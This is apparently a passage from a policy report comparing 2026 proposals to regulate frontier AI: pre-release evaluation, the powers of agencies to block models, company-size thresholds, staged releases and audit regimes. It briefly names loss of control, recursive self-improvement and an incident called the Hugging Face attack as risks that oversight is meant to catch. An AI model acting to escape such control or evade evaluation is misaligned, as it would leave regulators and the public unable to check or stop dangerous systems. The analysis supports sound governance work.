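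In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed binding rules for the largest developers. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research that could make the others worse. They would also publish the results and engage an independent evaluator to review their risk reports publicly. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei compares the idea to aviation, where aircraft must pass technical inspections before they enter service.

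Anthropic offers several options for giving a government agency the power to block models. The agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place

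The agency could then seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, a law could require the agency to go to court first or forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety standard, while under Anthropic's fourth ground somebody has to find a significant risk. If an evaluator had enough time and access but reported that nobody could tell whether the model posed a significant risk, the agency would have no clear reason to act. For models in Karnofsky's grey zone, the proposal therefore looks more like a permissive rule with good reporting than an approval system.

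### An evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI had published its own proposal on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) examines it clause by clause. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to CAISI, the government's testing centre, for evaluation before release, once CAISI has enough expertise. CAISI could recommend precautions but not stop the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

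Khan sees an advantage in not giving one official a veto over what a company releases to the public. The secrecy around the Fable 5 suspension strengthens that argument. But she considers the lack of a veto the weakest part of the design when the risk is a catastrophe, because neither disclosure nor later damages would undo the harm.

She also objects that the rule constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. Suppose 15 models a year need an evaluation, but CAISI can complete only ten. If its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models it evaluates, it will identify only 53% of all dangerous models, and developers can release even those. If models were refused whenever CAISI missed the deadline, five a year would be blocked whether they were dangerous or not. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would limit the harm from both errors as long as the backlog was short.

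Much therefore depends on CAISI's capacity. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. She expects the cost of scarce experts and secure computer systems to limit the centre more than the computing power needed for tests will.

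### When nobody can make a sound case

Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that evaluators examine the 20 largest of the hundred models, including all three dangerous ones. They show that five are safe and one is dangerous, but can't decide about the other 14, two of which are dangerous. If developers have to prove safety, the regulator blocks all 14 and the public loses 12B in benefits. If the regulator has to prove danger, it permits all 14 and the two dangerous ones do 2H of harm. Blocking all 14 is better if H is above 6B.

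Regulators therefore still face the original dilemma, but for 14 models instead of 20. Better tests would shrink this group further. An approval system is useful even with imperfect tests, because it gives developers a reason to pay for better ones. But if no developer can make a sound case for any frontier model, a strict approval rule amounts to a class ban. Officials under pressure to avoid that result might accept weak cases, and the public would then see official approvals that meant very little.

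A developer can sometimes make its case more easily by seeking permission for a more limited release. For example, selling Kestrel to twenty hospitals is much easier to justify than making it available to everyone, because the developer only has to account for twenty customers.

### Covering companies instead of models

A law can also cover developers above a certain size, whichever models they build. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends this approach, which American law already uses for banks and insurers. A company's duties might begin once it spends a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power.

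Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. It was almost certainly below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. A law that regulated OpenAI as a company would still have covered the model.

They also show how hard training compute may become to define. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, a legislature has to decide whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning from its users, its total compute might never stop growing. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Company spending raises accounting problems too, but auditors and tax authorities have much more experience with those.

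Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers come from a company's conduct, such as failing to stop an employee from sabotaging a safety system. They think the main task of regulation for now is to help governments and the public understand the risks. For that purpose, it makes sense to watch the few companies most likely to encounter those risks first.

Recent American proposals use company size as well as the size of the model or its training cost.

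| Proposal | Model or system | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
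| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing for training | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

Requiring a model to meet both a compute threshold and a company threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts small models from large developers, which loses the main advantage of covering companies. Suppose the compute threshold alone would cover 90% of dangerous models, the company threshold alone would cover 80%, and whether a model meets one is independent of whether it meets the other. A law that requires both would then cover 72% of dangerous models. A law that requires either would cover 98%, but it would also cover many more safe models.

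Revenue is a particularly poor sign of danger in a new company. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a frontier model but sold nothing yet would not count as a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, so it would avoid the yearly audit, though it would still have to report serious incidents. Anthropic's framework would cover the laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because either revenue or spending is enough to qualify.

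The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, has a larger gap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill's revenue test counts what the operator earned from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this would exempt a new system at launch. The bill also covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, because that attack involved an unreleased model and began in a test.

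Small developers are a problem for all these proposals. By the earlier estimate, a company could match a $70 million training run two years later for less than $5 million, far below every spending threshold in the table. Regulators who watched the large developers might have learned of the danger by then, but they would have no special power over the small company.

### What a limited release can reveal

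In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose twenty hospitals each give Kestrel 50 tasks a day for 30 days. If none of the 30,000 tasks causes a serious accident, the accident rate is below about 1 in 10,000 by the rule of three. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean 100 accidents daily. The developer could rule out a rate that high by releasing Kestrel to a few thousand customers next, instead of the whole public.

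Each stage should also add a different kind of user, because vetted hospital staff have no reason to attack hospitals. If a stage added ordinary customers whose identities the developer had checked, some would probably try to get past the filters and the developer could trace them, though the most determined criminals might wait for the public release.

Early access for defenders can also lower H, even if the developer learns nothing. If hospitals use Kestrel to repair half of the flaws that criminals could exploit with it, H might fall from 32B to 16B. The break-even chance of danger would then rise from 3% to about 6%, so a release that was too risky in January might be justified in June.

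Developers already do this, though no general law requires it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. However, GPT-5.6 had approval for a broad launch within weeks. A trial that short can reveal common faults, but not rare ones or attacks that take months to plan.

A developer can stage the release of an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights. It might host Kestrel for six months before releasing them. The FRONTIER Act would support this, because it treats publishing the weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment and public report. But hosting can't show what people will do once they can alter the model, and releasing the weights is irreversible. Khan also points out that the developer can no longer observe incidents after publication, so a system based on incident reports has a gap for open-weight models.

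### What auditors would check

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules or whether those rules are good enough. The first is easier because the auditor mainly needs the company's documents and access to its staff, while the second requires an opinion on how dangerous the models are.

Suppose a developer's safety rules would stop 80% of dangerous models if its staff always followed them, but staff follow them only 75% of the time. The rules then stop 60%. If audits raise compliance to 95%, the figure rises to 76%. Even perfect compliance can't raise it above 80% without better rules.

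The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit by a firm with no financial interest in them. For very large developers, a licensed organisation would also judge adequacy at least every six months and recommend corrections. The organisation could not itself stop a model, but if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

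The Secretary could then suspend the model provisionally for up to 45 days before making a full finding. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. The developer could demand a hearing, so officials could act on incomplete evidence only briefly, and a model that remained in the grey zone would eventually return to the market.

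The bill would give the licensed organisations conflicting incentives. Because developers would choose and pay them, they would have a reason to be lenient. But they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had recommended a sufficient correction, so they would also have a reason to recommend too many precautions. Victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

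Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, but admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Khan questions whether the country needs a private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could do the assessments itself.

Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan's revised version of the bill would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. There is still no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so auditors could more easily check a company's disclosures than judge how close it was to danger.

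Illinois has a law that requires large developers to undergo independent audits, but the state approved it only this year, so there has been little time to gather evidence on whether audits prevent harm. The federal bill, as introduced, might have displaced that requirement, because it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. It gave developers a year before the first federal audit but did not delay the limit on state laws, so there could have been a period when neither audit requirement applied. Trahan's revision would avoid that gap by leaving stricter state laws in place.
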